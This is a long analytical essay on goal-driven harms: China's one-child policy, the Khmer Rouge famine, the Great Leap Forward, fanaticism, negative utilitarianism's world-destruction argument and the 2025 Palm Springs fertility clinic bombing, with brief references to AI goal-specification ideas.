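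Wang and Cai answered that Goodkind's results actually required fertility to jump to 4.6, which they called absurd. At the start of the American baby boom, fertility rose by less than 0.5 in a year. They asked the journal to withdraw his paper. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018), a later reply, discussed the values behind such calculations. Goodkind said that demographers routinely estimate the effects of famines and should treat this policy the same way. He is right that an estimate does not justify a policy. But his range also covers the campaign of the 1970s, so it can't show what the one-child rule added, and the jump his large numbers require is hard to believe. Greenhalgh doubts that anyone can separate the effects of the policy from those of social change, because each influenced the other.

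The population target was meant to make people richer, and even the official number of prevented births would not show that the policy did so. China reached Deng's income goal by 1996, although its population in 2000 was 1.269 billion, nearly 6 percent above his target. Adding all 338 million births that the commission says were prevented would bring the 2000 population to 1.61 billion. The same output divided among that many people would still have left income per person at more than three times its 1980 level. This is only a rough check, because a larger population would also have changed total output.

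### How much the model mattered

In Greenhalgh's account, Song played a decisive role. According to the publisher's summary of her 2008 book, *Just One Child*, a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policymaking process between 1978 and 1980. Song's group wanted a strict, compulsory rule. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic, objected in key meetings that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable, but Song prevailed.

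Other scholars believe that the leaders had already largely made up their minds. Whyte, in *Modifying China’s One-Child Policy*, argues that Song's projections became "the rationale the CCP leaders were looking for". He, Wang and Cai note that the leadership was already considering a one-child policy in 1978, and that Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth planning, pushed hard for it. A Chinese-language essay, *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, traces the policy's origins further back, to the economic plans of the 1970s. In 1971 the government aimed to bring annual population growth down to about 1 percent in the cities and 1.5 percent in the countryside by 1975. In 1975 it lowered these targets to about 0.6 and 1 percent for 1980. On this view, the one-child rule was the next step in a series of tightening targets. Olsder thinks China would have adopted some population policy even if he had never met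 Song, though perhaps later.

Song's reports began a year after the leaders had started to discuss the policy, which counts against the idea that he invented it. The dates fit better with the claim that he helped a strict rule for nearly everyone win over milder ones. One serious alternative was to allow two children per couple, with a long interval between them. Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that this could have brought fertility down to about replacement level. It would not have shrunk the population to 700 million, so anyone who accepted that target had to reject it. But Whyte, Wang and Cai admit that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear, and no one can say what the leaders would have chosen without the projections.

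Either way, the model would have had little effect without a government that could enforce it. In the Netherlands, a demographer with the same equations could have done little more than publish a paper. China met all four of Scott's conditions for a planning disaster, including an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist.

### Why it took until 2015 to end the policy

Rural resistance forced a compromise within four years. From 1984, most rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. This became known as the 1.5-child rule, and it accommodated the preference for sons. Ethnic minorities had looser limits, and couples in which both partners were only children could have two. Yet Jiangsu and Sichuan, two very populous provinces, kept the one-child limit for almost everyone. If everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, nearly two thirds of the population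 would have had one child. The essay on the policy's origins criticizes these changes for correcting the one-child rule without ever openly rejecting it.

The policy's creators meant it to be temporary. The open letter of 1980 said that in thirty years, once population pressure had eased, China could adopt a different policy. Officials also promised a change if births fell too far. Fertility dropped below replacement level around 1990 and stayed there, but the limit remained for another 25 years. Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics* treats it as a puzzle that the government kept a policy with so many known harms longer than its creators had expected.

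Part of the explanation is how the state rewarded its officials. Toward the end of the 1980s, responsibility for birth limits passed from local birth planning workers, mostly middle-aged women, to Party secretaries and other powerful officials. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or his job, even if the local economy had done well. A county official had little reason to ask whether China still needed fewer babies, because his career depended on the number of local births. Birth control operations rose sharply in 1991.

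The target also distorted the data that could have shown it was obsolete. Parents hid births to avoid punishment, and local officials had their own reasons to report low numbers, so when surveys found very low fertility, experts could suspect that births were missing from the records. A Peking University policy paper, *建议尽快实行“普遍允许二孩与提倡适当晚育”政策*, used the 2010 census to show that most earlier studies had assumed too many missing children in the 2000 census, and so had overestimated fertility and underestimated how fast the country would age. The suspicion still had some basis, since the Hoover Institution cites a United Nations view that even the 2010 census missed about 30 million people, and may have missed more than a quarter of girls under 15.

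Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed revising an incomplete goal at intervals, provided that whoever pursued the goal did not interfere with the revisions. Birth planning did not meet that condition, because the commission that enforced the limit also produced the main estimate of its success and would have lost much of its purpose without the limit. Better evidence was available inside China the whole time, from areas with more than 8.4 million people in total where the government had allowed trials of a two-child rule with later births. According to the Peking University paper, over twenty years of experience there had proved the rule workable. From 2000, a group of Chinese and foreign researchers appealed to the government to relax the limits, but their appeals failed for more than a decade.

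In March 2013 the government merged the commission and the Ministry of Health into a new body. That November the government announced that couples could have two children if either partner was an only child. ThinkAdvisor's *China’s One-Child Policy* (2014) reports that only 700,000 of the 11 million couples who qualified had applied by August 2014. In 2015 the government announced that it would end the one-child limit, and from January 2016 every couple could have two children. In 2021 it raised the limit to three and then removed all penalties for exceeding it.

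In *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) judge that the policy ended at least ten years too late, and they partly blame academics who misinformed policymakers. Ending it earlier would have spared many people forced operations and fines, though it might not have raised births by much, since few of the couples who became eligible for a second child in 2013 wanted one. Part of the loss was irreversible by 2016, because the girls whom parents had aborted around 1990 would by then have been old enough to have children.

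## The Khmer Rouge: remaking a whole society for one ideal

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and renamed it Democratic Kampuchea. The movement's leader, Pol Pot, wanted to create within a few years a self-sufficient peasant society without classes, money or private life. While China's birth planners interfered with one part of people's lives, the Khmer Rouge tried to change nearly every part at once, and about a fifth of Cambodia's population died.

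### An ideal put into practice at once

The Khmer Rouge won a five-year civil war when they captured Phnom Penh, the capital, on 17 April 1975. The war and heavy American bombing had killed farmers and draft animals, and official records showed that rice production had fallen 84 percent since 1970. The new rulers immediately marched the cities' residents into the countryside and expelled foreigners, including the aid workers who had been supplying food. They later justified the evacuation by saying that the capital had too little food. In *Chapter 6* of his history of the regime, Dy gives another motive, which was to abolish urban living and build a new Cambodia on rice.

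In May 1975 the leaders presented plans for farming cooperatives, communal eating and the end of money. They shut the banks and destroyed some of the buildings, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. They also abolished markets and confiscated private property. Workers received food rations instead of wages. Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79* points out that China and Vietnam had introduced collective farming over several years, whereas Cambodia did it hastily and without preparation.

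Randle DeFalco, a lawyer who advised the Documentation Center of Cambodia, gives the fullest account of the hunger that followed. In *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* (2014), he reports that communal eating had spread to the whole country by early 1977. Everything, including wild plants and fish, belonged to the revolution, so people could not legally forage, keep a vegetable garden or cook at home. In one village, officials searched the houses every three days for rice and cooking pots. Two small girls there were so hungry that they ate soil, and they died while their eleven-year-old sister was away building a dam.

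The leaders called their program the Super Great Leap Forward, after the campaign Mao started in China in 1958. Pol Pot told party members in 1976 that Cambodia was "four to ten years ahead" of China, Korea and Vietnam. According to his former commerce minister, he had turned down Mao's offer of rice and asked only for two million hoes. His ideal had several parts, including equality, purity and self-reliance, so it was more complex than a target for timber or births. But he and his colleagues treated it as all that mattered and would not give up any part of it to feed people.

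### Three tonnes per hectare

The leaders planned to pay for everything else with rice exports, so they ordered farmers to grow an average of three tonnes per hectare, nearly three times the usual yield. Even in 2006, after more than a decade of peace and heavy investment, Cambodian farmers averaged only about 2.5 tonnes.

A draft Four-Year Plan from August 1976 forecast that Cambodia would produce 26.66 million tonnes of rice from 1977 to 1980 and export almost 7 million. Cambodia produced about 1.8 million tonnes in 1985, so the planned exports nearly equaled four harvests of that size. The party never officially released the plan, and much of it never took effect, but the leaders announced the three-tonne target in the party magazine and used it to set quotas.

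Pol Pot thought the target was realistic because his side had won the war. He said the economic fight would be easier than the fight against the Americans, and he ordered agricultural "offensives". People worked ten to fourteen hours a day in the fields, or dug canals and dams by hand. In many areas they also had to rebuild irregular rice fields as one-hectare squares. Like the German foresters' grid, the squares made it easy to calculate what each area should deliver. But the new field walls often interfered with the old irrigation channels. By one estimate, 70 to 80 percent of the regime's irrigation works were useless by the mid-1980s.

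The leaders demanded a fixed amount of rice from each zone rather than a percentage of its harvest. Suppose a district has 1,000 hectares and a quota of 1,000 tonnes. If the land yields the planned three tonnes per hectare, the farmers keep 2,000 tonnes. If it yields only 1.2 tonnes per hectare, they harvest 1,200 tonnes and keep 200. A harvest 60 percent below the plan thus leaves them with 90 percent less rice. If the state took a third of the harvest instead, they would keep 800 tonnes.

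Local officials had strong reasons not to report a shortfall. The party gave honorary flags to districts that claimed to have met their targets, and it purged the ones that fell behind. Many officials therefore exaggerated the harvest, delivered the rice and cut the rations. The leaders kept careful records of the rice that each zone handed over, but had no system for checking what people ate. Officially, everyone was entitled to about 850 grams of rice a day, compared with the 600 grams that the average Cambodian had eaten before the war, and the planners expected to serve dessert daily by 1979. But survivors usually remember two small ladles of watery gruel.

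In December 1976 a party leader, probably Pol Pot, admitted that three quarters of the country had failed to feed people properly. He attributed this to the party's policies not yet having reached every area, and called for stricter obedience to them. The party still claimed a national surplus of 247,000 tonnes of rice for that year, and in January state radio announced that 150,000 tonnes were ready for export. Those 150,000 tonnes would have fed about 685,000 people for a year at 600 grams a day. Nobody knows how much rice was exported in total, because few export records survive.

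Bad weather is a poor explanation for the famine. A flood and then a drought reduced harvests across Southeast Asia in 1977, but none of Cambodia's neighbors starved. In Cambodia itself, the 1975 harvest was small after the war, but the state took little of it and had not yet banned private cooking everywhere, and DeFalco finds no widespread famine that year. In 1979, after a Vietnamese invasion had removed the Khmer Rouge, the harvest was about 80 percent below prewar levels by one estimate. Foreign newspapers predicted a catastrophic famine, but DeFalco judges that none occurred, even though little foreign aid reached the countryside. Mass starvation came in the years between, when the state took fixed amounts of rice and stopped people from finding their own food. It introduced these policies at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which killed more people.

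### The hunt for enemies

The leaders often treated hunger as evidence of sabotage. In mid-1976 they sent Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, to inspect the Northwest Zone, the country's main rice region. She saw people without homes working in the hot sun while ill with diarrhea and malaria. Pol Pot had told officials not to send the old, the pregnant or small children into the fields, so she concluded that enemy agents had entered the highest ranks of the party. The party purged the zone and tortured its officials until they confessed to ruining the crops.

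After a bad harvest, Hu Nim, the minister of propaganda, reportedly suggested that the party bring back money to give peasants a reason to grow more. His colleagues had him arrested in April 1977, and he was dead by the end of August, after months of torture at the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh. In his confessions he wrote that the leader of the Northwest Zone considered a quota of four tonnes per hectare impossible without tractors. A confession under torture is poor evidence that the zone leader held this view, but the objection was correct. By then, people had few other places where they could put such objections in writing.

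The party also killed people because of who they were. It distinguished "base people", who had lived in areas it controlled during the war, from "new people", who had lived under the old government. In its slogans it called the new people prisoners of war, and officials gave them the worst rations and the hardest work. DeFalco cites an estimate that Cambodians with a secondary education had nearly a 30 percent chance of dying. In 2018 a joint Cambodian and United Nations tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and one of them also of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people.

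These killings made the famine worse. The Khmer Rouge executed many experienced doctors, and others hid their training to survive. The party instead put teenage girls with at most three months of training in charge of hospitals. Some injected patients with plant extracts dissolved in coconut juice and accused the starving of pretending to be ill.

### How many people died

Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, estimated the number of deaths by calculating the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975 and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979. After allowing for births, migration and deaths that would have happened anyway, he counted the people still missing as excess deaths. Because many inputs are uncertain, he ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values.

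His median estimate is 1.90 million excess deaths, or 21 percent of everyone who lived under the regime, and he is 95 percent confident that the number lies between 1.20 and 2.76 million. About 1.09 million people (range 0.73 to 1.46 million), or roughly 57 percent of the total, died violently, and the rest died of hunger, disease and exhaustion. This division is less certain than the total because it depends on a model of how famine and disease affect people of different ages.

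Two demographers working for the tribunal reached a similar estimate of 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, including 800,000 to 1.3 million violent ones, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results* (2010). The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge claimed 3.3 million deaths, and an article in The Phnom Penh Post once defended that figure by working backward from mass graves. If there were slightly more than a million executions, and they made up 31 percent of all deaths, the total would be about 3.3 million. But with Heuveline's figure of 57 percent, the total would be about 1.8 million. He puts the chance that the total exceeded three million at less than 1 percent.

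### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, which Pol Pot imitated and wanted to surpass, had already caused the deadliest famine in history. From 1958 to 1961, Mao's government tried to industrialize China rapidly while peasants farmed collectively and ate in communal kitchens. Estimates of the famine deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, with 30 million a well-known middle estimate. That is between 2.5 and 7 percent of a population of about 650 million. By Heuveline's figures, hunger and disease killed roughly 9 percent of Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge, a larger share than even the highest estimate for China.

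Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that even after the government took its share, the Chinese countryside kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. But the food was in the wrong places and, surprisingly, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. This was true only in the famine years.

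The economists blame a procurement system that was progressive and inflexible. It was progressive because the government took a larger share from more productive regions, and inflexible because officials set the amounts in advance and could not easily change them after a bad harvest. A made-up example shows how this could starve people on the better farmland first. In it, two regions have equal populations, and the government plans to leave everyone 200 kilograms of grain.

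| Grain per person | Productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest, 30 percent lower | 280 kg | 175 kg |
| Left to eat | 80 kg | 125 kg |

If people need 100 kilograms to survive, the average of 102.5 is just enough, but everyone in the productive region starves. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The data are poor because officials exaggerated harvests, so the economists estimated production from weather and land quality, and checked local death rates against the number of survivors born in each year. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to local officials whose political radicalism led them to take more grain.

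Cambodia's famine was also especially severe in the Northwest Zone, the country's main rice region. But the leaders had sent 500,000 to 800,000 new people there in 1976, to places without enough food or housing, so the zone differed from others in more than its quotas.

### False beliefs and the content of the goal

A plan can do harm because the planners have false beliefs about what it will achieve, or because their goal is itself harmful. Better information would prevent only the first kind of harm. In Cambodia, false beliefs and a harmful goal each contributed to both the hunger and the executions.

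| | Caused by false beliefs | Caused by the goal itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and disease | Quotas based on a tripled harvest; dams that failed | Bans on foraging and private cooking; refusal of most foreign aid |
| Killing | Executions of officials as saboteurs when crops failed | Killing people to create a society without classes or foreign influence |

If Pol Pot had received a perfectly accurate forecast in April 1975, he would have known that no amount of effort could triple the harvest, and that the officials who reported hunger were telling the truth. He could then have lowered the quotas and spared many loyal party members. But he would still have wanted to abolish private life, and he would have known which families were going to resist. Better information might also have prevented some of the class killings, since many victims were falsely believed to be plotting, but it would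 not have saved people whose existence the leaders considered an obstacle.

The Chinese famine is a better example of the information problem. Meng and colleagues write that the government meant to leave peasants enough food to work productively. If it had had accurate harvest figures and been free to change the quotas, it would have had its own reasons to take less grain from the starving regions.

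Rulers can also have the information and ignore it. DeFalco concludes that the Khmer Rouge leaders gradually learned what their policies were doing and continued to enforce them. He admits that no single document proves this, so he relies on the evidence as a whole, including the speech of December 1976. If he is right, the famine began partly as a mistake and continued because the leaders cared more about the plan than about the people who were dying. Leaders who count hungry people as enemies can even see a falling population as progress, whereas foresters who neglected the soil eventually lost the timber they wanted.

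### Does a perfect end justify any cost?

Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin both argued that the trouble starts with the idea of a final, perfect society. Popper, a philosopher of science who had left Austria before the Nazis took over, set out his view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and a later lecture, "Utopia and Violence". Utopians choose an ideal society, then judge every action by whether it brings that society closer. But people disagree about the ideal, and science cannot settle who is right. If the plan allows only one ideal, its supporters must persuade everyone else or crush them. They also have to silence critics for the many years the work takes, so they stop learning about their mistakes. Popper recommended instead fighting specific evils, such as poverty and disease, through reforms small enough to reverse.

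The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin asked in a 1988 lecture, "The Pursuit of the Ideal", what sacrifice could be too great for making humanity just and happy forever. Suppose a revolution will kill two million people and has a 1 percent chance of creating a perfect society, with ten million people in each generation. If each perfect life makes up for one death, the expected gain is 100,000 lives per generation, so the total matches the two million deaths after twenty generations. If the society lasts forever, any death toll is acceptable by this reasoning, however small the chance of success. Decision theorists would call this reasoning fanatical in their technical sense. The Khmer Rouge, however, did not think they were gambling, because they were sure they would succeed.

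Berlin answered that no such society is possible, however many people are killed to create it. Liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with mercy, so even a perfect government would have to give up some of one good to get more of another.

The calculation has weak points even for someone who believes in utopia. It justifies only the deaths that utopia requires, so a believer who can reach the same society without killing anyone has every reason to do so. It also gives no reason to hurry, because if the perfect society will last forever, waiting another generation is a tiny loss by comparison, and is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely. The Khmer Rouge had an answer, since Pol Pot warned that foreign enemies would crush Cambodia unless it became strong quickly. But his warning is a claim about the enemies and could be false, whereas Berlin's argument is about the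 end itself.

Many people have believed in a perfect society without killing for it. The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in the sixteenth century, own property in common, eat together, and refuse to fight in wars. The Shakers, who reached several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, gave up sex and private property to live as if heaven had already arrived. In Israel, members of the early kibbutzim shared their farms and dining halls and received no wages, much as the Khmer Rouge demanded of Cambodians. The kibbutzim took part in armed conflict with their Arab neighbors, but they did not force anyone to join or stay. When many of their members later wanted private income, most kibbutzim changed their rules to allow it.

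Popper could reply that these groups avoided his problem because anyone who disagreed could leave. They wanted a perfect community but did not try to impose it on a whole country. They also had little power, so we cannot be sure how they would have used a state. Still, the Hutterites expect an eternal reward, as large an end as anyone could imagine, and they have not concluded that it justifies killing. Nonviolence is part of their ideal, so nobody could reach it by force. Berlin's calculation therefore applies only to people who believe violence can achieve their end and who put no independent limit on the means.

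### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define fanatics by three features: certainty, belief in an evil enemy, and willingness to use any means. They argue that the most dangerous people have all three. A Nazi who kept an open mind could discover that he was wrong, and someone who hated his enemies but refused to use violence would do much less damage. The paper also distinguishes fanaticism from strong conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical aims, but he listened to evidence and opposed violence.

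The Khmer Rouge had all three features. One of their slogans said that the party's organization could not make mistakes. Someone that certain cannot learn from failure, as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rice target is impossible. He expects an impossible target to fail 95 percent of the time, and a possible one to fail 30 percent of the time because of bad weather or sabotage. One failed harvest should raise his estimate to 26 percent, and a third should raise it to 78 percent. If he starts at zero, no number of failures will change his estimate, and he will look for saboteurs after each one.

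To measure the effects of fanaticism, Althaus and colleagues collected 116 events since 1800 in which more than 100,000 people died from mass violence. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. Across the dataset, they attribute 174 million deaths, or 69 percent, to fanatical actors and 40 million, or 16 percent, to non-fanatical ones. Democracies account for less than 3 percent of the deaths.

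These numbers depend on choices the essay makes. It divides the Second World War into three entries, which affects how many of the top ten count as fanatical but not the number of deaths. It leaves out most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades because they happened before 1800. "Major cause" means only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes, and the essay stresses that its authors are not historians. The percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths, but the essay gives 266 million for all 116 events, which would make the fanatical share 65 percent.

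The most important choice is to count only intentional killing and exclude accidental famines. The paper argues that intentional deaths reveal what people ultimately want, and that as technology improves, the future will depend more on what powerful people want and less on their mistakes. For the same reason, it includes a survey about eternal punishment and asks whether fanatics would keep their values after reflection. The rule is meant to separate harm caused by the goal from harm caused by false beliefs, but Cambodia shows how difficult this is, because a famine that leaders cause by mistake and then knowingly continue is neither clearly accidental nor clearly intentional.

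How we count famine deaths from the Great Leap Forward makes little difference to the main result. Adding 30 million of them to the fanatical total would raise its share from 69 to 72 percent, and removing 30 million would lower it to 65 percent. Famines under governments that few people would call fanatical could matter more. One reader of the essay noted that in the nineteenth century, people in the British Empire used liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines. Adding 30 million deaths of that kind would reduce the fanatical share to 61 percent, still a majority.

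Other readers objected that the authors judge liberal states more leniently than communist ones. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesian anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. One of the authors replied that fanatical anti-communism drove these killings and that they violated liberal principles. A reader answered that communists say the same about Stalin. The author responded that American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public, and that the government later released the documents, whereas Leninists deliberately concentrate power in one party.

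That is a reasonable argument for liberal institutions, because a free press and independent courts do make crimes harder to continue. It is a weaker defense of how the authors assign blame. If a liberal government's crimes always count as betrayals of liberalism, no evidence could count against liberalism, and a communist could defend communism the same way. It would be fairer to judge both by what governments did in their name. Counting Indonesia's deaths this way would hardly change the totals, since even a million deaths are only 0.4 percent of 253 million.

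## Ending all suffering by ending all life: from a thought experiment to a bombing

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the only moral aim is to minimize suffering. It grew out of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which advised fighting specific evils instead of building a perfect society, and proposed replacing "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" with the least avoidable suffering for all. Someone who made minimizing suffering their only value would have a reason to kill everyone, because that would end all suffering. This danger is easy to miss because the principle gives nobody a utopia to kill for, so it sounds like a safeguard against leaders such as Pol Pot.

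### The benevolent world-exploder

The philosopher Ninian Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note that gave the view its name, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. His argument has five steps:

1. The right action is the one that leads to the least suffering.
2. If people go on living, some of them will suffer before they die.
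3. The weapon would cause no suffering and would prevent all of this.
4. The ruler therefore has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked, so the first step must be false.

The argument works however happy people are, because only suffering counts. Even if the world became a paradise in which the only future suffering was one person stubbing a toe, the ruler would still have to use the weapon to prevent it. Smart added that the killing need not even be painless, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people would outweigh the brief pain of being killed.

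Negative utilitarianism follows the pattern of extremal Goodhart. A negative utilitarian and her neighbors would support the same hospitals and famine relief, and would disagree only if someone could remove suffering by removing the people who suffer. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which can always use more matter, a negative utilitarian could fully achieve her goal, because suffering can't fall below zero. The simplest way to reach zero is to leave nothing alive.

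Popper did not hold this view. He was proposing principles for public policy, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), and alongside reducing suffering he included tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. J. J. C. Smart wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should stop us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in the sense used by Smart's brother Ninian. Ninian had mentioned the two extra principles, but he thought people justify them by the misery that tyranny causes in the long run. That justification no longer applies if nobody is left alive to suffer. This is a good answer to someone who values tolerance only as a way to reduce suffering, but it fails against someone who values tolerance for its own sake.

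### Counting happiness, or adding a rule against killing

A negative utilitarian can soften the view by counting happiness as well, but giving more weight to suffering. Let H be all future happiness, S all future suffering, and w the number of times more that suffering counts. The ruler should then spare humanity if

H > w × S.

Suppose H is 100 and S is 20. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the right side is 60 and humanity survives. If it counts ten times as much, the right side is 200 and the ruler should use the weapon. Under this softer view, our survival therefore depends on how well life goes and on the choice of w. Even under ordinary utilitarianism, where w is 1, a painless end would be right if suffering exceeded happiness.

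Another version holds that no amount of good can make up for certain terrible evils. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held a view like this and raised the world-destruction problem against it himself in 1955, three years before Smart. His version would rule out destroying the paradise with the stubbed toe, but not a world that contains torture, as ours does.

A more reliable solution is to add a rule against killing. Socrethics, a website on the ethics of suffering, describes philosophers who see that negative utilitarianism could become totalitarian and therefore require any attempt to improve the world to respect human rights. It suggests that the result resembles a party or movement within a democracy. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* starts from two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to rule oneself, and adds a rule for cases where they conflict. Smart's ruler would end everyone's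 suffering by violating their need to rule themselves.

Smart predicted this kind of reply. He thought that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would override the other principles. He is right if the rule against killing is only one consideration to be weighed against suffering, since enough suffering will always outweigh it. An absolute rule would hold however much suffering there was, but a person who accepts such a rule has more than one explicit value, as the peaceful Hutterites do.

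### Practical reasons not to try

Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who finds it appealing to give happiness no moral weight, points out that a negative utilitarian has strong tactical reasons to compromise with others. People who cooperate are more likely to achieve at least their most important goals. An attempt to end humanity could also backfire. If only humans died, there might be more wild animals, many of which starve or die young, and nobody would be left to help them. If all animals died as well, creatures that suffer could evolve again.

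The tactical argument depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose the future contains 100 units of suffering, and a failed attempt would add 10 through injuries, fear and reprisals. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of success would, on average, prevent 1 unit and add 9.9. Trying would be better than doing nothing only if the chance of success exceeded about 9 percent. Almost nobody has ever had odds like that, so in practice the argument gives negative utilitarians a good reason to be peaceful. It gives no such reason to Smart's ruler, whose weapon is certain to work.

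Knutsson also describes a stranger argument that could apply even to the ruler. The universe may be so large that many agents elsewhere reason much as we do and face similar choices. If the ruler decides to destroy what others value, his decision is evidence that those agents will also do things he would hate. If there are enough of them, the expected harm could outweigh the benefit. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which people should consider their decisions as evidence of what others will do, as well as what their decisions cause.

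Some utilitarians answer that a good person should develop habits that would stop her from killing, because people who constantly calculate tend to make bad decisions. Knutsson does not think this solves the problem. Killing everyone could still be the right act according to utilitarianism, even if a person with good habits would never do it. When the stakes are high enough, it might also be best for a few people with the power to kill everyone, such as a president or dictator, to lack those habits.

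### The same argument against ordinary utilitarianism

Ninian Smart thought that ordinary utilitarianism did better because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that most lives are more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that a classical utilitarian doesn't need such pessimism. A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, so he should also kill everyone if he could replace them with beings whose total was higher. The following example uses made-up numbers and assumes that all the killing is painless.

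| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Negative utilitarian total | Classical utilitarian total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People go on living | 100 | 60 | −60 | 40 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happier beings replace everyone | 300 | 90 | −90 | 210 |

The negative utilitarian chooses the empty world and the classical utilitarian chooses the replacements, so the people alive today die either way. The negative utilitarian ranks replacement last because it contains the most suffering. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected classical utilitarianism partly because of the replacement problem. Knutsson observes that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, but still cite the empty world as a problem for negative utilitarianism.

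Knutsson goes further and argues that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He compares it to a police officer shooting an attacker or a vet putting down a sick animal to end its suffering. The first comparison is weak, because the officer protects people who then go on with their lives, whereas Smart's ruler kills the people he is supposed to protect. The vet is a closer match, but most of us would want a human patient's consent, and the ruler doesn't ask for it.

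Knutsson's main point holds even without this further claim. Anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of the world-exploder and then adopts classical utilitarianism has to explain why replacement is more acceptable. The danger therefore comes from treating one total as the whole of morality, whether that total is suffering or happiness, as it is for people who want to fill the universe with pleasure, so negative utilitarianism is still unsafe.

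### What people who give priority to suffering believe

Few philosophers accept the strict view Smart attacked. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists academics who have supported negative utilitarianism or something like it. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist call themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family", but Knutsson counts them among those who endorse the world-destruction argument against the strict version. J. W. N. Watkins described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian", but he too rejected the version Smart found in Popper. Clark Wolf defends a related principle for social and population choices.

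There seems to be no survey of what such people think about violence. In the paper discussed here, Knutsson relies more on practical reasons against violence than on a moral rule. The commentary *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* suggests that negative utilitarians might have a reason to stop promoting their view, because knowing that some people seriously hold it could make others suffer. It presents Häyry's addition of autonomy as an alternative.

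Outside universities, the idea that it would be better if there were no people is more often a form of antinatalism, the belief that it is wrong to have children. The South African philosopher David Benatar made antinatalism better known with a 2006 book arguing that coming into existence is a harm. He does not conclude that people should die, and says in The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) that suicide is another kind of harm, so it can't undo the harm of coming into existence.

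Pro-mortalists disagree with Benatar and think death is better than continuing to live. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backward, want all life capable of suffering to end, including animals. An antinatalist like Benatar can get what he wants if people freely choose not to have children, but a pro-mortalist who acts on behalf of people who enjoy their lives has to ignore what they want, as Smart's ruler does.

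FBI official Akil Davis said antinatalism had existed as a movement for at least ten years before the agency saw any violence from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). The first attack came in May 2025.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, set off a car bomb outside the American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The clinic was closed at the time. Hernandez (2025) reported the next day, in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, that Bartkus was the only person killed. Four others were injured. The blast gutted the building but damaged no embryos (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

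Bartkus said in an audio recording he left, "I would be considered a pro-mortalist." He chose a fertility clinic because he saw IVF as close to the purest expression of the belief that life is good, and he acknowledged that the bomb might kill someone. Based on an FBI affidavit, the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

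Federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, with providing material support to terrorists. They alleged that he had sent Bartkus chemicals for explosives and had spent two weeks early in the year at Bartkus's house, where the two ran experiments in a garage. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained and deported him to the United States, where FBI agents arrested him at a New York airport. The charge carried up to 15 years in prison.

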